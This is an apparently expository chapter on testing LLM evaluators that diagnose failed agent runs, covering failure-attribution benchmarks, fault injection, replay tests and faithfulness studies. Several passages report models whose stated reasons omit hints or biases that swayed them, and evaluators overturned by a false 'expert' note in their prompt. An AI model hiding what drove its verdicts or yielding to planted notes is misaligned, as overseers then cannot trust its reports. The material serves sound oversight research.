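The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures by teams of agents. GPT-4o, the main model in the study, had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The figures below are averages across two kinds of team and across runs where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

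| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Seeing more of the log helped the model name the agent, which requires comparing what several agents did, but seeing less at a time helped it name the step, probably because it is hard to pick one place out of a long text. On the longer logs, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by first using the whole log to choose an agent and then going step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised accuracy on the step from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the log.

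Reading the whole log was also more accurate than reading step by step when answers within five steps of the right one counted as correct, with success rates of 43% and 34% on the longer logs. That tolerance covers 11 steps, about twice the length of a typical *GUIDE* segment, so an evaluator that misses the exact step may still direct an auditor to roughly the right part of the run.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, *TRAJDEBUG* repeated the whole-log test on the same failures, using newer models that had no access to the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the right step in 46.8% of the shorter runs and 27.6% of the longer ones. GPT-4o had scored 13.5% and 3.5% under the same conditions.

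But the task remains difficult. Across seven collections with 869 failed runs, the seven models that received the whole log named the exact step of the decisive error 20.0% to 31.3% of the time on average. The system that *TRAJDEBUG* introduces had the best average, 34.11%, using a model that averaged 25.69% without it. The system first looks for conflicts between what the agent did and something it should have respected, such as an instruction or an earlier observation, and discards any conflict for which it can't quote both sides. It then groups related conflicts and checks whether the agent later repaired the error or the error affected the outcome. Finally, a model chooses the decisive error from the candidates that remain. The system was right in 52.75% of customer-service runs but only 24.41% of coding runs, which averaged about 120 steps.

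One reason for the low scores is that most real errors in a failed run are not decisive. Annotators examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. Of these, 50 were decisive, 205 were later repaired by the agents, 22 had no effect, and 104 persisted to the end. An evaluator that picked one of the 381 at random would always report a real error, but it would report a decisive one only 13% of the time. The task was also hard for people, who agreed only moderately on which steps contained errors (κ = 0.54) and less on what became of those errors (κ = 0.38).

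An airline customer service case shows how a symptom can be mistaken for a cause. A customer had changed two flights and wanted to upgrade to business class for at most $200. Upgrading both cost $408, so the customer asked about upgrading only the outbound flight. At step 25, the agent offered this for $152, although the airline requires all flights in a booking to be in the same class. The system then charged for two business-class seats, and the payment failed. The agent tried another gift card, a split payment, and a card that had already failed, and eventually transferred the customer to a human.

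An evaluator that judged only the last part of this run would find several failed payments and might recommend checking the balance first, but that could not have made the upgrade possible. Blaming the first consequential error would also have been wrong. At step 13 the agent had left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations, but correcting this would not have prevented the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* chose step 25, as the human annotators had.

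Identifying the exact step may matter less when an agent only needs advice for another attempt. *TRAJDEBUG* also gave its diagnoses to an agent that had failed some of 264 customer-service and coding tasks. Judging from the reported percentages, the agent went from 207 solved tasks to 235 with these diagnoses, and to 231 with advice from a single reading of the log by the same underlying model. The more accurate system added only four tasks, and without a comparison with plain retries, it is unclear how much either kind of advice helped.

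### When several causes are defensible

Low scores on naming the decisive error may partly reflect disagreement among experts about which error was decisive. Suppose the agent that overwrote the presentation had begun by writing a plan that ended with "save the file". One expert might blame the plan for leaving out the new name. Another might accept the plan as a summary and blame the keystroke at step 6. A third might blame the agent for stopping without checking the folder, when it could still have created the missing copy. Correcting any one of these would have produced the requested file. The rule that the earliest error counts does not resolve the disagreement, because the experts disagree about whether the plan was an error.

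*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim et al., 2026) shows that this is common in practice. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed 289 runs by teams of agents. They could mark any number of steps as causes of failure, and for each they explained why and wrote what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one example, two experts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to search the web first, while the other thought it acceptable to begin by writing code.

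Experts sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something, rather than because they have different perspectives. If only one of three experts marks a step in a long log, the other two may have judged it acceptable or overlooked it. Readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

MP-Bench scores an evaluator on how well it ranks the steps in a run, giving the most credit when the steps marked by all the experts come first. The best model scored 0.44 out of 1 on the longer runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter runs, where a random ranking scored 0.31. From these scores, In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look incapable by wrongly assuming a single right answer.

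That is probably true of some failures, but it can't explain all of them. In the customer-service runs that *TRAJDEBUG* used, any two annotators chose the same decisive step 91% of the time, yet the best system found it in only 53% of runs. Seeing suggestions from the same three models may have made the annotators agree more often, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The coding runs fit the argument better. In 24 of the first 110, no two of the three annotators agreed on a step, and the benchmark excludes those runs. Tests with injected faults avoid the problem because the error's location is known from the start, but they have other weaknesses.

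An auditor should therefore not reject a diagnosis just because they would have blamed a different step. They can better test it by checking whether correcting the named step would have made the run succeed. An evaluator can also report several candidate causes. In MP-Bench, asking three different models once each and ranking steps by how many models named them matched the experts better than asking any one model three times. On the longer runs, the combinations scored 0.48 to 0.50, while the same models on their own scored 0.37 to 0.44. Answers from different models varied more than repeated answers from the same model, so asking a second model is more likely to reveal a missed cause than asking the first model again.

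### Knowledge that the run does not contain

*GUIDE* gave 39 mistaken verdicts on e-commerce runs, mainly because it lacked business knowledge, such as the rules for when an order is finished or the state in which a supplier's product listing should end up. Zhai and colleagues do not report how many of the 39 this explains.

Suppose an agent fills in a product listing, presses "Submit" and sees the message "Awaiting confirmation". On one platform, the supplier is then done, but on another, the supplier still has to confirm the price on a second page. The screenshots and the instruction "list this product" are the same in both cases. An evaluator that applies the wrong platform's rule will miss an error on the second platform or raise a false alarm on the first.

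A human auditor who doesn't know the platform is no better placed than the evaluator to judge a diagnosis, and may approve a wrong one after carefully checking every screen it cites. Someone who handles such listings every day would notice the mistake immediately. For specialised work, who performs the audit may therefore matter more than how much of the run they read.

Errors of this kind also repeat. If the evaluator is wrong about when a listing is finished, it will misjudge every run that ends in the same state, so the agent may appear to have a frequent fault. But one correction can then fix many diagnoses. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding a short description of the platform's rules to the prompt, which is a promising remedy for this reason, although they did not test it.

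## Whether a diagnosis shows how the evaluator reached its verdict

Adding a platform's rules to the prompt helps only if the evaluator made its mistake because it lacked them, and its diagnoses may not show whether that was the cause. A diagnosis can describe the run accurately, reflect what led the evaluator to its verdict, do both, or do neither. The table shows each combination for the overwritten presentation. In every row, the evaluator marks the last subtask as failed.

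| Diagnosis | What led to the verdict | True? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ctrl+S saved over the original file." | The evaluator saw the keystroke and compared the file names. | Yes | Yes |
| "Ctrl+S saved over the original file." | The evaluator fails any save without a confirmation message. | Yes | No |
| "The save did not finish." | The evaluator took the lack of a confirmation message as proof that the save had failed. | No | Yes |
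| "The save did not finish." | A note in the evaluator's prompt called the agent unreliable. | No | No |

An auditor who checks step 6 and the folder can rule out the false diagnoses but can't tell the top two rows apart. To distinguish those two rows, someone has to change what the evaluator sees, for example by adding a confirmation message to the screenshot and checking whether the verdict becomes "success".

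A faithful diagnosis helps readers predict the evaluator's verdicts on other runs. If it shows that the evaluator relies on confirmation messages, readers can predict that the evaluator will miss a save to the wrong file in a program that confirms every save.

Faithfulness also matters for finding bias. Suppose an evaluator looks harder for faults when its prompt names a competitor's model as the agent. Every fault it reports may be real, so auditors who check its diagnoses would find nothing wrong, even though it overlooks the same faults in other agents' runs.

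If an auditor checks 50 diagnoses chosen at random from a large collection and all are true, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the collection is false, however the diagnoses were produced. This bound applies only to that collection, so trusting the evaluator on a new program requires some idea of what it relies on.

### Reasons that name a real error

When an evaluator's verdict is right, its stated reason usually is too. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. Each model wrote a short reason and then chose the better answer. Another model checked the reasons for 700 correct verdicts, 100 per model, and judged that 622 (89%) named the planted error. A person reviewed the other 78 and accepted ten, which raises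 the share to about 90%.

On a harder set of pairs, the share ranged from 44% to 92% depending on the evaluator. These figures are based on very few reasons, and the 95% interval for the lowest share is 11% to 78%.

About one correct verdict in ten therefore came with a reason that missed the error, close to the rough figure Pan and colleagues found with older models. But Li and colleagues compared the reasons with the errors they had planted, so they measured whether the reasons were correct, not whether they led to the verdicts. A model can name the invented fact and still have chosen the other answer for its style.

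### Influences that the reasons leave out

To test faithfulness, researchers add something irrelevant to the prompt and check whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call an evaluator *cue-invariant* if

Pr(v | X, C) = Pr(v | X),

where v is the verdict, X is the material to be judged and C is an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming the author. If the cue does change the verdict, a faithful explanation has to mention it.

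Miles Turpin and colleagues did the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the answer and did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, the models' reasoning mentioned using it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

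Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on what counts as acknowledgement, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

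Which text a developer reads also matters. Reasoning models first write a long "thinking" text, which many applications hide, and then a visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which these models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These shares are rough because the search counted words such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear for other reasons, and because a model might have chosen some of the wrong answers without the hint.

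A diagnosis in *GUIDE*'s format is part of the visible answer, so a developer who uses a reasoning model and saves only the diagnosis may discard more revealing text in the model's thinking. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote most of the critiques in *Counsel*, used hint-related words in its thinking in 93% of 819 cases but never in its visible answers.

Evaluators also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose between two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and to give a reason. When they swapped the labels on factual explanations, the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer changed by 30 percentage points, but none of its reasons mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's rate changed by 32 points, and 57% of its reasons mentioned the dates. On creative writing, only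 5% of its reasons did, though its bias was almost the same. How often an evaluator's reasons mention an influence may therefore depend on the kind of task.

### A false note to evaluators with tools

These evaluators had only text to go on. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators that can open files and run tests rely on what they find. The study used four evaluators and about 980 agent runs involving files, databases, web research and code. Each evaluator judged every run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then judged the run three more times with a note in its prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

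| Evaluator | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Some verdicts would have changed without any note because the evaluators' answers vary, but this probably explains only a small part of the effect. A much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the run, overturned 8% of correct verdicts, and that figure includes ordinary variation. Sonnet's low rate may be partly due to the data, since Sonnet produced the runs in two of the five collections. On the other three, the note overturned 21% of its correct verdicts.

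Three people compared the evaluators' records with and without the note for 97 of the verdicts that became wrong. In 73% of these cases, the evaluator had investigated about as well as it had without the note and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. In 18% it had searched less thoroughly, and in 9% it had invented a fact or a requirement.

For the two Claude models, overturned verdicts were slightly more common when investigations were longer. Ambiguous runs may both take longer to check and make a note more likely to change the verdict, so this correlation doesn't show that investigating made the models more suggestible.

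An evaluator's stated reasons need to be assessed separately from its verdict. In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The evaluator confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the run, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The verdict is wrong, but the stated reason is probably the real one, and a reader can see at once what went wrong.

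In the other, an agent answered a research question and cited a web page in a footnote without giving its address. The evaluator accepted the footnote in all three attempts without the note, but failed the run in all three attempts with it. The reasons that Brown and colleagues quote are about the missing address and another questionable link, and do not mention the expert. An auditor would find that the address is missing and might approve the diagnosis. The auditor could learn that the note made the difference only by comparing the two sets of attempts.

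Brown and colleagues measure how easily a note sways evaluators with tools. They do not report how often the evaluators mentioned the note, so their study does not show how often evaluators conceal it.

### Does writing the analysis first make it the cause?

In *GUIDE*, the reasoning comes before the verdict but may not determine it. The verdict may already be fixed as "fail" before the model writes any reasoning, or the model may write a sound analysis and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from it, as the evaluator did with the 200 records.

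Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, examined whether DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reached their answers before finishing their written reasoning. They trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the written reasoning revealed it. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, it cut the text by at most 30%, and much more of the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer.

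If evaluators behave the same way, the analysis of an obvious fault may often justify a verdict already reached, while the analysis of a difficult subtask is more likely to have shaped the verdict. Nobody appears to have tested this on diagnoses of agent runs.

A more direct test is to change the analysis and see whether the verdict changes too. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested question-answering models this way, by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. How much the answers changed varied greatly between tasks, so we cannot tell from the order of the text alone whether a verdict depends on the analysis.

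Tapwal and colleagues tried to make evaluators stick to their analysis. Five small models compared pairs of summaries with false labels stating who had written each one. Many of the pairs were paraphrases of equal quality. The researchers then revealed the true labels. Evaluators that had received a list of criteria changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases. Evaluators that first had to write notes with quotations, and then score the summaries using only those notes, changed theirs in 5% to 22%.

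This suggests that fixed notes can keep a verdict from changing, but it does not isolate the effect of writing the analysis first. Under the instruction to use only the notes, the models also had to disregard new information such as the revealed labels. In the other condition, the published prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so those evaluators did not have to write any analysis beforehand.

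An analysis can be unfaithful even if it determines the verdict. In the footnote example, the expert's note may have led the evaluator to treat the missing address as serious in its analysis, and the analysis may then have led to the verdict. The analysis would still be unfaithful because it leaves out the note, without which the verdict would have been different.

### Looking inside the model

If the written reasons are incomplete, the activations might reveal more. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained probes on seven small models to find the decisive error in failed runs from the Who&When dataset. For each step, a probe calculates a score

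s(x) = w · x̂ + b,

where x̂ is the standardised activation at the end of the step, and w and b are learned from runs in which people marked the error. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probe for Qwen 7B found the right step in about 30 of the 63 shorter test runs, while the model itself found it in nine with the best of three prompts. In the 28 longer runs, the probe found it in eight and the model in two. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have the information but do not express it.

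That conclusion goes a little too far. Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labeled examples, so it may have picked up regularities in the dataset, such as which agent usually makes the decisive error. A classifier trained on simple features like the agent's name and the step number would show how much this matters, but the paper compares the probe only with prompting and a method called grafting.

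Grafting changes the model's computation by finding the parts of the model that attend most to the faulty step and adding their selection to the parts that write the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's score on the shorter runs from 9 to 19, so the model can use at least some of the information when someone connects it to the output.

However, the experiment does not explain how the model reaches its ordinary answers. If the model names the wrong step even though information about the right one is present, something else produced its answer, and the probe does not identify it. The models also named only a step and wrote no diagnosis, so the study cannot test whether written diagnoses are faithful.

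Finding where a verdict forms in a model is easier than finding out why. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) edited the activations of 41 evaluators and found that the edits typically began to change the verdict at a layer a little over halfway through the model, earlier than the layer where a probe could first read the verdict. A developer who knows the layer still does not know whether the evaluator relied on the keystroke, the file name or a missing confirmation message.

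### What dividing the run makes visible

Subtask diagnoses let a developer test one step of this process. Because *GUIDE*'s final model receives no screenshots, a developer can remove the complaint about Ctrl+S from the fourth diagnosis, run the final call again several times, and see whether the verdict changes. If it stays "fail" with no complaint left, the final model was relying on something else. The same edit is much less informative with an evaluator that processes the whole run in one call, because the screenshots are still in its input and can lead to the same verdict.

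Work on ordinary questions also gives some support for dividing the task. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that models' stated reasoning was more faithful when the models split a question into subquestions before answering it.

But the final model may respond to a diagnosis's wording as well as its content. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a note claiming that a failed run contained every type of error, then asked which types it contained. When the note attributed the claim to an earlier AI evaluator, Sonnet marked 38% of the types it would otherwise have left unmarked. When the note attributed it to an automated checker, Sonnet marked 62% of them if the claim included "definitely" and 22% if it included "possibly". Sonnet could inspect the run, but *GUIDE*'s final model cannot, so that model may find a confident but false diagnosis even harder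 to reject.

The diagnoses are as opaque as before, because each comes from a model whose computation the developer cannot see. If the diagnosing model marks every save as failed when there is no confirmation message, but writes "Ctrl+S saved over the original file", the final model will correctly use that sentence to fail the run. Each written step follows from the one before, but none includes the diagnosing model's actual reason, which was the missing confirmation message.

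## How to test an evaluator's diagnoses

An evaluator that marks every unconfirmed save as a failure can still be useful if its diagnoses are right often enough on the runs a developer cares about. The developer can measure how often they are right without looking inside the model. People can check a sample of diagnoses, software can plant errors and count how many the evaluator finds, and the agent can try the proposed fixes. If the evaluator does well on these tests, the developer also has to rule out that it relied on a shortcut.

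### Checking a random sample

If people check only the errors an evaluator reports, as *Counsel*'s raters did, they can measure its precision (the share of reported errors that are real) but not how many errors it misses.

Suppose an evaluator has judged 6,000 subtasks and marked 600 as failed and 5,400 as successful. A developer draws a random sample from each group. Of 100 reported failures, 80 are real, which suggests about 480 real errors among the 600. Of 300 reported successes, six contain an error, which suggests about 108 errors among the 5,400. The evaluator's sensitivity, the share of errors it catches, is then about

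480 / (480 + 108) ≈ 82%.

Only 2% of the successes the evaluator reported were wrong, but it marked so many subtasks as successful that it missed nearly one error in five.

Finding no errors in the sample doesn't mean that there are none in the rest. If a share p of all reported successes is wrong, the chance of finding no error in m random checks is (1 − p)ᵐ. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

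Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of reported successes are wrong. In the example, that is up to 54 subtasks, so the evaluator's sensitivity would be at least about 90%, taking the 480 as given. With only 30 error-free checks, the bound rises to 10%, or 540 subtasks, and the evaluator might be missing more than half of all errors.

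The rule assumes that the checks are independent. The diagnoses of six subtasks from one run may all be wrong for the same reason, so checking 300 subtasks from 50 runs can provide little more information than 50 independent checks. Spreading the sample over many runs and tasks is better.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Reviewers should therefore judge each subtask before reading its diagnosis, with access to the rest of the run and the files the agent changed. They should also compare some whole runs with the user's instruction, since a requirement the agent never attempted may have no subtask to sample.

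A random sample is a poor way to test an evaluator on rare errors. If an agent overwrites a file in one in every 500 subtasks, a sample of 300 will more likely than not contain no such case. The developer would learn that this error is rare, but not whether the evaluator can recognise it.

### Injecting faults into correct runs

To get enough examples of a rare error, a developer can create them. In a correct run of the presentation task, the agent opens the "Save As" window and enters the new name. Software can replace these actions with Ctrl+S and record the screens that follow. The two runs then differ in one known respect. Programmers have long checked their tests this way, by adding bugs to working code and seeing whether the tests fail.

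The developer should show the evaluator both runs, because an evaluator that flags nearly everything will also flag most faulty runs. *Paired discrimination* corrects for this:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [y(τᵢ) − y(τᵢ⁰)]

Here τᵢ is a faulty run, τᵢ⁰ is the clean run it came from, and y is 1 if the evaluator flags the run and 0 otherwise. Δ is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean versions. An evaluator that flags 80% of the faulty runs and 60% of the clean ones has a Δ of only 0.2.

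*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much difference the correction makes. A script simulates a customer-service agent that always follows the correct procedure: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. Software then changes one step to create each faulty run. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Four of these types, such as refunding without checking eligibility, leave the reply to the customer unchanged.

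An evaluator that received only the customer's request and the agent's reply could not detect these four types, but it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged their clean versions just as often, so Δ was zero for each type. The evaluator tended to flag replies that announced a refund, including 13 of the 17 clean runs with a full refund. The fault types that software could insert only into refund cases therefore seemed the easiest to detect.

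When the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. The instruction mattered as well as the evidence. When the model saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, Δ on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

The step-checking evaluator still missed 41 of 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appeared in the record. The evaluator checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run. The 50 promises were repeats of four sentences. The evaluator caught one of these, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. A developer who had tested only the voucher sentence would have concluded that the evaluator checks replies well. Injected faults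 of one type therefore need varied wording, because 50 copies of one sentence are much weaker evidence than 50 different sentences.

Taking the majority of three answers did not help, because most misses occurred in all three. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs and named the right step in 222 of those, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs. A good score for locating known faults therefore doesn't show that an evaluator can tell a faulty run from a clean one.

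A test of an evaluator that writes diagnoses has to check whether the diagnosis is right, as well as whether the evaluator detected the fault. In the five fault types where the error was something the agent did, the larger model named the exact step for all 209 faults it detected. But across all six types, it assigned the wrong type to 74 of the 257 faults it detected (29%). Some of these labels were defensible, since one error can fit two categories. A test of *GUIDE* could use a stricter standard, counting a fault as found only if the evaluator marks the altered subtask as failed for the right reason and marks the same subtask as passed in the clean run.

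Even if the evaluator raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of the evaluator's flags would be right.

### Injected faults in medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the same method to agents that read and write patient records in a simulated hospital system. Software inserted 416 single errors into copies of 193 correct runs. The errors included using the wrong patient's record, prescribing ten times the right dose, skipping a required laboratory check and misreporting a value. Six models with downloadable weights judged every run. The table shows their average results when prompted to check each step.

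| What the evaluator received | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The record system's responses helped most, since an evaluator can't recognise a misreported laboratory value without seeing the real one. The agent's own reasoning made evaluators worse at detecting this error, lowering its Δ by 0.18. The evaluators may have given more weight to the agent's account than to the record, though the study did not test this.

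Ghafouri also included 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of an order or adding a zero after a decimal. If an evaluator flagged these too, it might be reacting to signs of editing instead of clinical errors. The harmless edits made little difference to discrimination.

Misreported values were the hardest errors for the evaluator even with the full record (Δ = 0.45). In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations that included the contradiction between the reported value and the record. The evaluator had detected these nine errors but weighed them wrongly, which a clearer rule in the prompt might correct. A test that looked only at verdicts would count them as undetected.

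Combining evaluators helped only a little, because they tended to miss the same errors. The best single model reached a Δ of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85. A majority of the models caught 87% of the faults, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The checker caught all 38 skipped laboratory checks, all of which the benchmark's own grader accepted.

### Shortcuts that give the answer away

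An evaluator can also find injected faults for the wrong reason. Inserting an error may leave traces, and an evaluator that recognises them will score well without checking anything against the rest of the run.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for such traces in three benchmarks. One of them, Who&When Pro, is a successor to the Who&When dataset. Its creators added an instruction to the agent's prompt that made it err at one chosen step, then let it continue. An evaluator has to name that step. In 311 of these runs, each 30 steps long, an agent plays a text game about household tasks.

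A simple word-based classifier found the injected error in all 311 runs, although it read one step at a time and had no access to the task or the other steps. An evaluator should have to compare steps to find an error such as declaring a book ready to be placed before finding it. GPT-4.1 received the whole run and found the error in 58.8% of runs. Without the agent's written reasoning, the classifier's score fell to 21.2%, so it had been detecting the error from the reasoning at the faulty step. That reasoning may contain traces of the injection, or the agent may have stated the mistake so plainly that no comparison was necessary. The tests can't distinguish these possibilities.

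The position of the agent's written reasoning also revealed which step was faulty. In 310 of the 311 runs, the reasoning stopped at that step, so a rule that always chose the last step with reasoning was almost perfect, even though it ignored the content of the reasoning.

Even if the data contains a cue, an evaluator may not use it. To test this, Xu and Gao left the error in place and filled the empty steps after it with plausible reasoning about the task. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most nine percentage points. Two smaller models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had scored 99.7% to 100% before the change, and they lost between 31 and 99 points. Most of their advantage over GPT-4.1, which would have looked large on a leaderboard, depended on where the reasoning stopped.

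Developers can run similar tests on their own data by checking how well an evaluator does when it receives only one step, or only the positions of the steps, and how well a trivial rule does. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) argue in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that scores for locating errors should be reported as a gain over a rule based on step position. They found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets, because that is usually where the agent gave up. An evaluator that locates 70% of errors on such data may have learned only to name the last step.

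The scoring method can also make a trivial strategy look as good as a capable model. In another benchmark, evaluators have to name every faulty agent in a team. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly right answers counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Why results on injected faults may not transfer

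The third benchmark contains both injected errors and errors that agents made on their own. A classifier that read only the current step and GPT-4.1 each located 82 of its 163 errors, but not the same ones:

| Evaluator | 108 injected errors | 55 natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| One-step classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The tie comes entirely from the benchmark's mix of errors. A developer who chose the classifier for its results on injected errors would have a poor evaluator for natural ones. Part of the difference may come from the subject matter, since all the coding errors were injected. But in a separate set of 468 failures from a single kind of task, the wording of a step again helped identify only the injected errors.

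Other results support this. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave three current models whole runs and asked them to find the decisive error in each. The models identified the exact step in 15% to 18% of runs from the original Who&When and in 68% to 72% of runs from Who&When Pro. These benchmarks differ in more than how the errors arose, but a gap this large should discourage anyone from using a score on injected faults to predict performance on natural ones.

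Mohammadi compared injected and natural faults in the same customer-service setting. When a model played the agent, 13 of 60 runs broke a rule or ended badly, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking evaluator flagged six of these, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a solution. The injection software never produced such replies.

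This suggests that the gap exists partly because developers can inject only errors that someone has thought of. An injected error also interrupts an otherwise correct run, whereas a naturally failed run often contains several errors, some of which the agent later repairs. When an agent makes its own mistake, it usually goes on to reason as if the mistake were true, which makes the mistake look more plausible. Finally, injection starts from a correct run, so it leaves out tasks that the agent cannot do at all.

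Injected faults are therefore better for exposing an evaluator's weaknesses than for proving its reliability. An evaluator that misses an obvious planted overdose will probably miss real ones, but one that catches it may still miss an overdose that the agent has justified in its own reasoning.

### Replaying a run with the fix

If a diagnosis identifies step 6 as the error and "Save As" as the fix, a developer can test it by restoring the computer to its state just before step 6, replacing Ctrl+S with "Save As", and letting the agent continue. This test applies the definition of a decisive error.

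*DoVer*, a system by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), does this for teams of agents. A model proposes which step went wrong and rewrites the plan or instruction given at that point. The system then resumes the run three times. If at least two attempts succeed, it counts the diagnosis as validated. If the agents carry out the new instruction in at least two attempts but make little or no progress, it counts the diagnosis as refuted. On three sets of research tasks, the outcomes for 234 diagnoses were:

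| Outcome | Diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Validated | 49 (21%) |
| Partially validated: clear progress but no success | 16 (7%) |
| Refuted | 46 (20%) |
| Inconclusive | 123 (53%) |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. The system told the agent to open the file, which it did, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the system told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down one screen instead, so the diagnosis may still have been right.

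A success after the fix may also be luck, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) warns. If a run resumed without any fix had a 28% chance of succeeding, a useless fix would pass the two-out-of-three rule about 19% of the time.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this luck. Their benchmark uses 62 failed runs by agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads the run, names a step t and proposes one replacement action a′. The software resumes the run five times with a′ and five times with the agent's original action a, which serves as a placebo. The score is

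repair = success rate with a′ − success rate with a.

Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. When the software picked a step at random and repeated the original action as a placebo, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. This is surprisingly high, since the benchmark includes only runs that rarely recovered (3.5% of the time) when resumed just before the agent's first irreversible action. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where the run resumes, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the fix.

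In one run, the agent calculated refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Most models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five for the placebo. Two models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, although it succeeded in three of five attempts when it repeated its original refund. A reader might have found this last diagnosis plausible, even though following it made the agent fail more often.

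### What a changed outcome proves

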